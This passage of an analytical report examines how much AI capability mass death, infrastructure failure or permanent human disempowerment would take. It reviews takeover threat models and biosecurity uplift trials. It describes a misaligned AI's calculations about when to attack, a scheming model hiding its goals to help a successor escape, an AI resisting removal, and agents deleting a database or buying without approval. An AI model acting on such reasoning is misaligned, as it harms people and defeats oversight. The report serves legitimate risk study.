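# How much AI capability it takes to cause mass death, cripple infrastructure or permanently end human control

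## What a capability floor is and the outcomes it is measured against

People who warn about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) have different disasters in mind. An AI system might kill a very large number of people, knock out the power, water and communications that a modern country runs on, or permanently take the major decisions about the future away from humans. A system able to cause one of the first two disasters may be far from able to take permanent control, because a country can lose millions of people and still have a government, an army and engineers who know which data centre to switch off. People often assume that an AI able to do one of these things could do them all.

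Much of the worry concerns misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system's goals can differ from the ones they wanted. Misalignment does not require consciousness or malice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an unreviewed preprint, that a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour on its own, and so can a person who misuses a system that works as designed.

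It is easy to overlook how much ability a catastrophe takes. The philosophical paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) begins its takeover argument by assuming an artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) that has the capacity to dominate humanity. It then adds a reason for the system to do so and concludes that it will. This is a fair way to set up a dilemma about an AI's goals, but it doesn't show how much ability domination takes or what a system well short of that level could do.

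Some experts describe serious harm that does not depend on an AI able to rule the world. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, a survey with several rounds in which respondents can revise their answers. One respondent expected that by 2030 the most advanced models would reliably finish tasks that take a human software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought this enough for misaligned systems to mount sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Another expected a growing number of narrow systems, each optimising something like profit or the running of a power grid, and many smaller failures that do real economic and social harm. These are two respondents' opinions, not a finding of the study.

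### The floor

A capability floor is the lowest level of AI ability at which a particular outcome becomes feasible, given the world's defences and the access the AI has. For example, how skilled an AI must be to start a deadly epidemic depends on how fast health agencies spot outbreaks, how quickly manufacturers can make vaccines, and whether the firms that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. Better defences therefore raise the floor even if the AI doesn't change.

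Greater access lowers the capability floor. Researchers use the term "affordances" for the tools, permissions, money and physical means through which an AI can act. A head of state with authority to launch a nuclear arsenal can kill millions without being unusually clever, and so could a mediocre AI with the same authority.

So a model is not above or below a floor in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki compare a model in an isolated test environment with an identical model that talks to users, calls software tools and contributes to important decisions. The software is the same and the risk is not. Suppose a model can write working attack code. On a machine with no network connection it is probably below the floor for causing a blackout. With remote access to a grid operator's control system, and nobody checking its commands, it may be above. (Even a model that only produces text has some influence,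 they note, through the people who act on what it writes.)

Both forces appear in *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It forecasts that people will run powerful AIs autonomously, at massive scale and with substantial scope to act, because doing so will be very productive. In the other direction, control techniques, which are safeguards designed to work even if an AI acts against its operators, might raise the capability an AI would need to escape.

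Different outcomes will usually have different capability floors. Writers on AI strategy similarly distinguish a major strategic advantage, which is enough power to do catastrophic damage, from a decisive one, which is enough to dominate the world.

Treating a capability floor as a single level of ability is too simple. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reports no consensus on which abilities an AI would need to cause a serious loss of control, what smaller skills make up those abilities, or at what level they become dangerous. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether an AI must be able to copy itself before there is any danger of it surviving and adapting outside human control. Nobody has a good account of how abilities combine, either. A system that is fairly good at both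 hacking and persuasion might manage something that a brilliant hacker with no social skill could not.

Sienicki and Sienicki put the same thought in symbols. They write a system's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for the relevant cognitive abilities, a for autonomy, r for the resources the system can reach, d for the authority people have delegated to it, k for its coordination and coupling with other systems, and η for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. They give F no particular form and put no numbers in, so the formula predicts nothing. It is still a useful reminder that anyone who states a floor in terms of c alone has quietly fixed the other five.

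### Ability, access and inclination

Whether an AI can cause a disaster is a separate question from whether it will. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up one philosophical definition of capability, that a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". "Tried" is meant loosely here, so researchers can test for an ability without first settling whether a machine can really try.

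Stix and colleagues use compatible terms. Capabilities are what a system can do under ideal conditions, when testers have drawn out its best performance and given it enough resources. Propensities are what it tends to do in real use. They divide access into "affordances", the opportunities to act that exist in the system's environment, and "permissions", what it is authorised to do with them. For example, an AI needs both a working connection to a social media site and permission to post there before its posts appear, but lacking either one does not change its ability to write them.

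Tests that mix up ability, access and inclination are hard to interpret. A model that fails to break into a network during an evaluation may have lacked the skill, lacked a tool that its users would give it, or not seriously tried. Only ability and access affect whether a model is above a capability floor. Inclination affects what happens once it is there, and a person can supply that. An obedient AI used by a terrorist is therefore as far above the floor as a misaligned AI with the same skills and tools.

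Ability and access are not fully separate, because an AI with enough skill at persuasion or hacking can obtain access that nobody planned to give it. Stix and colleagues warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances and permissions, or find its way around restrictions. The limits its operators set on the first day would then be a less reliable guide to what it can do a year later.

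### The outcomes

Mass-casualty harm, in which a great many people die, is the simplest of the outcomes. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They count a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, even if some region escapes unharmed, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They left the range in between vague and saw no need for a precise cut-off. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, simplified this to a single threshold of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage "or more". Many past events qualify. Bostrom and Cirkovic's partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and both world wars, and humanity recovered from all of them.

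Crippled infrastructure means that essential services such as electricity, water, hospitals, ports or communications fail widely enough and for long enough to seriously harm a country. Deaths may follow, but the definition doesn't require them. There is no agreed threshold for how much disruption is enough. In 2011 the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment counted a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event if it caused at least $100 million in direct losses. Laws and company safety policies set their own thresholds.

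Sienicki and Sienicki also define the other outcomes, which are permanent. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Killing billions of people is not extinction if anyone survives. Even if the survivors are too few to reproduce, extinction happens only when the last of them dies. People live all over the planet, and some of them depend very little on the systems an AI might break, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain how the harm would reach them too.

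In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable, and recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technology.

Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term future and has no realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if people remained numerous and prosperous. Handing decisions to machines does not count as disempowerment while people can still take them back. Meaningful influence requires working institutions through which people can challenge decisions and change the goals that AI systems serve, but it does not require anyone to oversee every action an AI takes.

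Each of these permanent outcomes is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The outcomes can overlap, and none has to come before another. Disempowerment can begin without a disaster.

"Permanent" is hard to apply because survivors who have not rebuilt after two hundred years might do so after three hundred. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. There is also a philosophical dispute, which Greaves discusses in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, over whether to define existential catastrophe ex post, by how things turn out, or ex ante, by what an event does to humanity's prospects at the time. Suppose a war leaves the survivors with one chance in a hundred of rebuilding, and they happen to rebuild. The war was an existential catastrophe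 ex ante, because it removed nearly all of humanity's expected future, but not ex post.

A smaller problem is whose survival counts. Bostrom and Cirkovic define an existential risk partly as a threat of extinction to "Earth-originating intelligent life". Under a literal reading, an AI civilisation that outlived humanity might count as survival. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the end of *Homo sapiens* as existential, but they acknowledge that this classification would have to be revised if successors were considered to carry on humanity's prospects.

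### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues looked for a definition of loss of control that policymakers could use, because existing definitions cover very different events. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. A coding assistant that recently wiped a company's production database, despite explicit instructions to change nothing, would satisfy a broad reading of the European wording but fall far short of the report's definition.

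The Apollo team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate an economic cost, and it placed these on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more damage and halting the process it has already started. It does not include how hard it is to repair the damage already done.

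They used this to define three degrees of loss of control. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Examples are the database incident and a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at enormous cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here, including engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The remaining four scenarios belong here, and all end in human extinction.

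The team marked off Deviation at about $1.4 billion, a 2011 US government threshold for a cyberattack on data after adjustment for inflation. The top of the scale sits at $550 trillion. Both axes are logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale, $1.4 billion scores 62, and the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe scores 88. An event can therefore be a global catastrophe by their standard and still fall well inside the Bounded range.

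The literature contains so little about persistence that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes of their graph. Every scenario therefore falls on a diagonal line, and the graph has only one dimension in practice. This is defensible for blackouts and pandemics, since longer ones generally cost more, but it fails for an event that is permanent and does no economic damage. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of scope, citing its uncertain nature, so their taxonomy of lost control has no worked example in which people survive without control. Their concept allows for such a case, since they describe the upper boundary as the point where humanity loses control over its future absolutely, but their dollar measure does not. The two axes are still worth keeping if they are measured in something other than dollars.

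### Four hard cases

A pandemic that kills 50 million people and then ends is very severe, at five times the 10-million line. Its persistence depends on why it ended. If health agencies stopped it, the harm could be interrupted. If it ran out of people to infect, it was very persistent while it lasted. Either way it is Bounded, because it ended, and it is none of the permanent outcomes unless something else also went wrong.

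A month-long blackout across a large country would almost certainly cause more than $1.4 billion in damage and so count as Bounded too, though it could easily fall short of a global catastrophe. Its persistence is hard to judge. If engineers cut the AI off on the first day and spent the other 29 replacing damaged equipment, those 29 days would look like repair, which does not count. But patients would keep dying in hospitals without power, which looks like a process nobody has halted yet. In one of Apollo's scenarios, which is harder to contain, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. The AI resists removal even after people take the systems offline, and recovery is slow but does happen.

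A painless transfer of all authority to AI is the opposite case. Nobody dies and the economy may well grow, so the severity in dollars is zero or less. Under the verbal definition, which is based on how many people an event affects and how much, the severity might be close to the maximum because the transfer affects everyone. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on whether it is permanent, which the word "painless" doesn't specify. If voters could reverse the transfer next year, and AI systems would comply, then people have delegated a great deal but lost nothing permanently. If there is no realistic way to reverse it, it is permanent disempowerment, which is an existential catastrophe even though nobody died. That conclusion also depends on values, as Sienicki and Sienicki accept, because people can disagree about which forms of influence matter and whose.

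In the last case, an AI launches an attack that kills billions of people and destroys the AI as well. Severity is near the top of the scale. Persistence is mixed, because no AI is left to stop but soot from burning cities could ruin harvests for years. This is not a takeover, since the survivors are under their own control. The AI would not need to be able to govern people, run an economy or keep its own hardware working afterwards. Whether the outcome is Bounded or Strict depends on whether the survivors can ever rebuild. This chance has its own term in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula for total risk. Stix and colleagues give a nuclear winter followed by a prolonged collapse of agriculture as an example of an existential catastrophe. Under the preprint's definitions, a "prolonged" collapse would not be enough, and the people living through it could not know whether it was permanent.

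## Enough power to do catastrophic damage, and enough to dominate the world

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the higher of these two levels a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a set of technological and other advantages that would let an AI achieve "complete world domination". He had in mind an AI so far ahead that it could set up a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, and use it to determine the future.

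Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* compares this kind of lead to the early Cold War, when the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them and the Soviet Union did not. Some senior American officers wanted a preventive war while the gap lasted. Eisenhower balked at the likely death toll, and Soviet bombers and missiles later closed the gap. The United States could certainly have killed millions of people in those years, but it is much less clear whether it could then have ruled the Soviet Union or stopped every other country from building a bomb.

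### Sotala's lower threshold

Kaj Sotala, who wrote on AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, first used Bostrom's standard of a decisive advantage. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he listed four ways AIs could gain one, including a gradual handover of economic power. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he proposed a lower standard, a major strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead, in technology or anything else, that is "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". His definition of "catastrophic" comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic, with the threshold at 10 million deaths.

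The full chapter, published in Polish as Sotala's *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), starts from two claims that most arguments about dangerous AI combine. The capability claim is that an AI could become able to seriously harm human welfare. The value claim is that it might act on values that conflict with humanity's. Sotala deals mainly with the capability claim. Other writers often put this claim in Bostrom's terms and say that an AI could gain a decisive advantage.

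He objects that this is stronger than the argument needs. He imagines an AI attack on human civilisation that kills all or a large part of humanity and destroys the AI as well. The AI would not dominate the world, so it would not have a decisive advantage, but it is hard to deny that the attack would be a catastrophe. It is therefore enough to claim that an AI could gain a major advantage.

Bostrom's definition concerns what an AI could achieve, so the case works only if the AI had no better plan that would have left it in charge. With that assumption, the inference is sound. It also holds beyond the 10-million threshold, up to human extinction, so at least one kind of existential catastrophe does not require the ability to dominate.

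Concentrating on decisive advantages still makes sense, because if people can cope with an AI that could take over the world, they can probably cope with a weaker one. Sotala accepts this but sees two drawbacks. If world domination by an AI turns out to be extremely unlikely, the rest of AI safety may look irrelevant too. And some defences could prevent a takeover without preventing mass death. For example, keeping nuclear command off every network makes a government harder to overthrow but doesn't protect anyone from an engineered virus.

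Sotala considers a major advantage much more likely than a decisive one. A major advantage should be at least as likely, since an AI able to dominate the world could presumably also do catastrophic damage to it. That it is much more likely is his own judgement, and he gives no numbers.

His definition is loose because he does not say how large the risk of a catastrophe must be. Many people pose some risk, including careless technicians in virus laboratories. The definition also sets a threshold in deaths, so an AI that could black out a whole country for a month might not count as having even a major strategic advantage.

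### Crucial capabilities

An AI would not have to be better than people at everything to cause catastrophic damage short of dominating the world. Sotala calls the abilities that a given harm requires its "crucial capabilities", and he concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. An AI that was superb at one of these and mediocre at most other things would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense, but it could be as dangerous as one for that kind of harm. He allows that an AI might also be able to take over the world with only the abilities needed for that.

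An AI needs only the kinds of intelligence that matter for causing the harm. This answers the common criticism that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence is not a single quantity.

How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends on the defences it faces. Sotala considers an AI a catastrophic risk when its offensive ability in some crucial domain is enough to overcome those defences. The same reasoning applies to world domination. According to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today.

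Human-level ability can be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sotala points out that the American and Russian nuclear arsenals could probably kill most of humanity, and he credits the values of the people in key positions with preventing this. One crucial capability can also help an AI gain another. An AI that is good at manipulation could recruit people with laboratory skills, and one that is good at hacking could find material to blackmail them with.

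Sotala does not claim that his list is complete, and he does not say how much skill in any of the three would be dangerous. Those thresholds have to come from evidence about each kind of harm.

### Why domination asks for more

The EA Forum entry suggests that domination may take much more power than threatening destruction, because a dominant power might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. Pimpale turns this into a test, under which an actor has a decisive advantage if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while continuing its own development.

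Pimpale's test also requires the "plausible political will" to do so. A bioweapon that killed 99% of people and spared a chosen few would count as decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which would never use it. The requirement makes sense for predicting what states will do, but it is better to leave it out of a capability floor, because willingness is a separate question.

Critics doubt that an AI lead would turn into domination so easily, and Pimpale collects their reasons. Building a new superweapon takes electricity, physical experiments and time as well as intelligence. Armed forces have to learn to use it, and it may not work properly the first time they use it. The victim may still be able to fire a few nuclear missiles. The leader's secrets may leak. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that a decisive advantage is possible in theory but argues that rivals who believed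 in it would strike first, with cyberattacks or bombs, while data centres are still easy targets.

The chance that one project gains a decisive lead depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If one system went from human level to far beyond it within days, its owner might gain technology that is otherwise decades away. Pimpale expects systems like today's language models to take months or years at the fastest, which would give several projects time to advance together and make a decisive lead less likely.

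Retaliation is the hardest of these problems. Nuclear deterrence works if a country's leaders are able and willing to order a second strike, if enough of their weapons survive the first, and if the damage would matter to the attacker. Pimpale concludes that an attacker must break at least one of these conditions to gain a decisive advantage. A misaligned AI might not care about losing cities, but unless it was prepared to be destroyed, it would care about losing the power stations and data centres it runs on.

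These are good reasons to think that dominating the world takes a lot of capability. They are much weaker reasons to think the same of catastrophic damage, because retaliation cannot undo deaths. Leaks even increase the risk of such damage, because a stolen model ends one actor's lead but leaves more actors able to do harm.

### Reasons to wait

An AI between the two levels could do catastrophic damage but could not take over. If it is misaligned and plans ahead, it seems to have a good reason to behave well until it can win. Sotala states the choice with a simple model from Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. The AI attacks if

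P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

where P is its own estimate of the chance of success and U is how good each result is by its own standards. Shulman draws a fairly reassuring conclusion. As an AI's chance of winning falls, so does its motive for conflict, compared with cooperating.

Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on AIs that can take over very easily and in many different ways, so that failure hardly enters the calculation. If the chance of success is well below 100%, it matters how bad failure would be for the AI and how good its best peaceful alternative is. It also matters how far ahead the AI's goals reach, since an AI that wants only to deliver a coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes longer than that. Carlsmith assumes that the AI reasons roughly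 in terms of expected value, which he admits is far from obvious.

Sotala adds that while an AI depends on the human economy for electricity and spare parts, any attack that damages the economy endangers its own supplies. Unlike a gun, which can be aimed at one person, a pandemic threatens everyone, including the people who keep the power on. So the attacks that would kill the most people are the least attractive to an AI that wants to survive, at least until it is self-sufficient, meaning it could keep running with no humans left.

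### Reasons to act early

Waiting is also dangerous for the AI. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the same forum, describes a system still in training that has a goal its developers did not intend. Further training might change that goal, or the developers might replace the model with a better one. The developers may see little difference between one unintended goal and another, but the AI would lose its chance to achieve the original one. An AI that expects this may attack before it is ready.

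Rival AIs create the same pressure. If two systems could each take over the world given enough time to prepare, the longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Each then does best to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned prototypes of modest ability. The prototypes attack because they expect their chances to be even worse once a stronger system appears, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

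But an AI may not lose everything when its developers replace it. It might find a way to protect its goal during training, or expect later models to share that goal. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), describes a hypothetical GPT-6 that hides its misalignment and tries to empower GPT-8 so that GPT-8 can escape. GPT-6 can wait because its successor will act in its place. The report also describes how an AI might act early without attempting a takeover. If it doubts it could ever take over, it might pursue its goal openly during training, and the training process would then modify it.

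Sotala argues that an AI with only a major advantage, too small for outright victory, could still threaten limited harm to get more resources or push events in a direction it prefers. This could make sense if the AI believed that nobody could trace it, if it had human allies to protect it, if it controlled an organisation that nobody could attack without enormous collateral damage, or if stronger AIs were already causing so much trouble that this one was not worth pursuing. Without some such protection, a threat would mainly reveal which system people needed to switch off.

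Other goals do not require domination. An AI might want only enough independence to defend itself against more powerful AIs. Carlsmith notes that escape could be easy while takeover remained very difficult, so an AI that would be satisfied with escape has much less reason to wait. Escape itself does not kill anyone, so it is relevant to this report only if the AI is willing to do great damage while escaping or to avoid capture.

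### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attack now would succeed with probability p₁. An attack later would succeed with probability p₂, provided the AI is still in place with its goal intact, which has probability s. If a failed attack and losing its place are equally bad for the AI, and it has no worthwhile peaceful option, it does better to act now when

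p₁ > s × p₂

If p₁ is 0.03, p₂ is 0.5 and s is 0.05, waiting gives the AI a 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% chance of success. Attacking now gives it a 3% chance, so it attacks now, even though it expects a 97% chance of failure.

This result is sensitive to s. With the other two numbers unchanged, the AI prefers to wait once s is above 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06, so it acts early only if it is more than 94% sure that it would lose its chance by waiting. That might be realistic for a model whose developers are about to retire it, but it is a strong assumption for AIs in general. If the world's defences improve almost as fast as the AI does, so that p₂ is only 0.1, the AI acts early whenever s is below 0.3.

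*Can the AI afford to wait* suggests that an AI would compare how fast its goal decays with how fast its chances improve. Suppose its chance of success is 3% now and doubles every year. If its goal has a 60% chance of lasting the year, waiting raises the chance of success to 3.6%. If the goal has only a 40% chance of lasting, waiting lowers the chance of success to 2.4%, so the AI should act now.

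A peaceful alternative can make a small chance of conquest not worth taking. A commenter on the post objects that an agent weaker than the rest of the world combined would consider other strategies before a doomed attempt at conquest, as people do. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI, failure is worth 0, and a reliable deal with humans is worth 0.05. A 3% chance of success is then worth 0.03, less than the deal. But the AI would prefer the deal only if it believed that people would keep it and had a goal that it could partly achieve.

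### Misjudged strength

All of this assumes that the AI estimates its chances correctly. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a player in a staged online-game video who charges in before his team is ready, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that the first attack will come from whichever AI overestimates itself most. titotal illustrates this with a simulation of 1,000 AIs secretly planning to take over. Each guesses how many years' worth of resources it needs for, say, an 80% chance of victory. The guesses average 10 years, which is the right answer, with a standard deviation of 2. Most of the AIs are roughly right, but the first attack typically comes after about 3.8 years, because the AI with the lowest guess attacks first.

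With 10 AIs instead of 1,000, the first attack usually comes at about 7.5 years, which is still too early. With three, it has a decent chance of being on time. (Three independent guesses are all 10 or higher one time in eight.)

In a second version, developers release better models over five years. The preparation time a model actually needs for a takeover falls from 10 years to 1, and the models become better at estimating it. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. titotal could reverse the result only by making takeover extremely hard at first. When the time needed fell from 100 years to 1 over half a century, even the overconfident early models were still preparing when an accurate later one attacked. When it started at 70 years instead, the first attack was again premature.

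titotal warns against taking these figures as predictions, and the assumption that every AI guesses independently is doubtful. A thousand copies of one model would probably make the same mistake, which makes them more like one guess than a thousand. The simulations also assume that every AI is hostile, so they say nothing about how common such AIs would be.

People also disagree about whether dangerous AIs would be so badly mistaken. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* expects any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity to behave quite rationally. Another replies that an AI could understand the world well and still reason poorly about its own values and future selves, because developers had never selected it for reasoning well about them. Sotala thinks people cannot rely on an AI to hold back just because attacking would be irrational, though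 irrationality could also make it hold back when attacking would benefit it.

If the most overconfident AIs are also the weakest, many early attacks will be feeble. The dangerous case is an AI that is good enough in one crucial capability to kill millions but judges its chances so badly that it tries to take over the world. This is plausible because a system can be excellent at biology and poor at geopolitics, but titotal's model doesn't estimate how likely such an AI is.

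### Failed attempts

A failed attempt to take over the world can still kill a great many people. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, and one in five failures kills at least 10 million people. On average, 3 attempts would succeed and about 19 would fail but cause a global catastrophe. The one-in-five figure is arbitrary, but these catastrophes would outnumber takeovers as long as more than about 3% of failures were that deadly.

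Repeated attempts also make success more likely. Ten independent attempts, each with a 3% chance, have a 26% chance of producing at least one success if nobody learns anything from the early ones. titotal expects people to learn quickly, and thinks that several failed attacks would lead to very strict controls or a ban on advanced AI. But *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers possible warnings such as an AI-caused pandemic or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and concludes that there may well be none that produces an adequate response. Sotala worries that the damage from one failure could make the next one worse, because weakened institutions would make it harder to coordinate against another AI.

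## What it takes to kill very large numbers of people

A failed bid for world control might kill anywhere from nobody to millions of people. The abilities and access an attacker needs depend on the number of victims. This is easiest to see in steps, from tens of deaths to thousands, 10 million, a billion and finally everyone.

### From tens of deaths to a billion

Killing tens of people takes little ability. People with no unusual skill have done it with guns and vehicles, and a badly designed program could do the same if a hospital let it set drug doses without supervision.

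Killing thousands of people usually takes organisation as well. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people without any scientific expertise, but they had money, training, secrecy and a way onto the aircraft. Attackers who had to make their own weapon have often killed fewer people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a great deal of money, but its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed a little over a dozen. Poison does not spread from person to person as a disease can, so killing more people takes more poison and better delivery. AI can help with only part of this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed within hours to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. To do harm with that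 list, somebody would still have to make one of the molecules in quantity.

Killing ten million people, the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, takes a harm that keeps spreading after the attacker has finished, an arsenal that a government has already built, or the collapse of services that millions of people need to stay alive. A contagious disease doesn't have to be especially deadly to reach this level. The World Health Organization estimates that there were about 15 million excess deaths associated with Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021, although the disease killed only a small fraction of the people it infected. An AI trying to cause a similar pandemic would need a working laboratory, or people who had one, and a pathogen that spread faster than health agencies could respond. The main difficulty for an AI trying to use nuclear weapons would be getting past the people and procedures that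 guard them.

A billion deaths would be about 12% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 3%, based on a common estimate of 50 million deaths. To kill a billion people, a disease would have to be very contagious and very deadly, and stay that way while governments closed borders and laboratories worked on vaccines. A large nuclear war might also kill a billion, mostly through failed harvests. In either case, the attacker has to outlast months or years of countermeasures, so a single clever move at the start may not be enough.

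### The gap between knowing and doing

Biology is the best test of how much easier AI makes mass killing, because a disease can spread by itself and researchers have run experiments on the question. Nearly all of these experiments measure uplift, which is how much an AI raises a person's chance of completing a difficult or harmful task compared with other tools. They provide much less evidence about what an AI could do without a human partner.

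Chan and colleagues conclude that the uplift from AI is real but mostly affects work done on a computer. Someone who knows how to make a pathogen still needs laboratory skill, much of which is tacit. People learn it by practice and struggle to write it down, like judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The person also has to obtain equipment and biological materials without alerting anyone, and then scale up production, since a small sample that works in a dish is far from being a weapon.

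AI helps most with the knowledge part. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on hard problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores existed for four sets of problems, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

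The study is limited because only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks and everyone knew whether they had AI. More fundamentally, a model could often supply the answer itself, and nobody had to handle a living cell.

### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with the physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters developers use to block dangerous requests.

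The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised with a virus not known to cause disease. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out the procedure and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

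The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose before the trial began, was completing three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference this small (P = 0.759). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI lowering the success rate, leaving it unchanged or more than doubling it.

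There were some signs that AI helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

Because few people completed the central tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis after the trial that pooled all five tasks. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and their model puts the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the study tracked. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because researchers have more freedom to find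 a pattern when they choose an analysis afterwards. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) had predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower still, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

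### What the trial cannot show about 2026 models

The participants used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 arriving only in the last weeks. They struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Better models could fix such errors, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that already make fewer of them. Other difficulties may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

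Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case for the most advanced systems. Novices may also become better at using AI, and software that connects a model to laboratory machines could help them more than a chat window does. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, because participants were given a laboratory and materials and didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The 1.4-fold estimate could therefore understate the uplift from today's models, and the success rates could overstate how often novices working in secret would succeed. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

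Chan and colleagues also report an analysis that argues people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge. It found that current leading models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus from commercially made DNA. Accurate guidance is a necessary step, but Hong's participants often failed even with a helpful adviser. Hong's trial does give the analysis some support, because more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which experts had expected novices to find difficult without a teacher.

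### Uplift for people who already have skills

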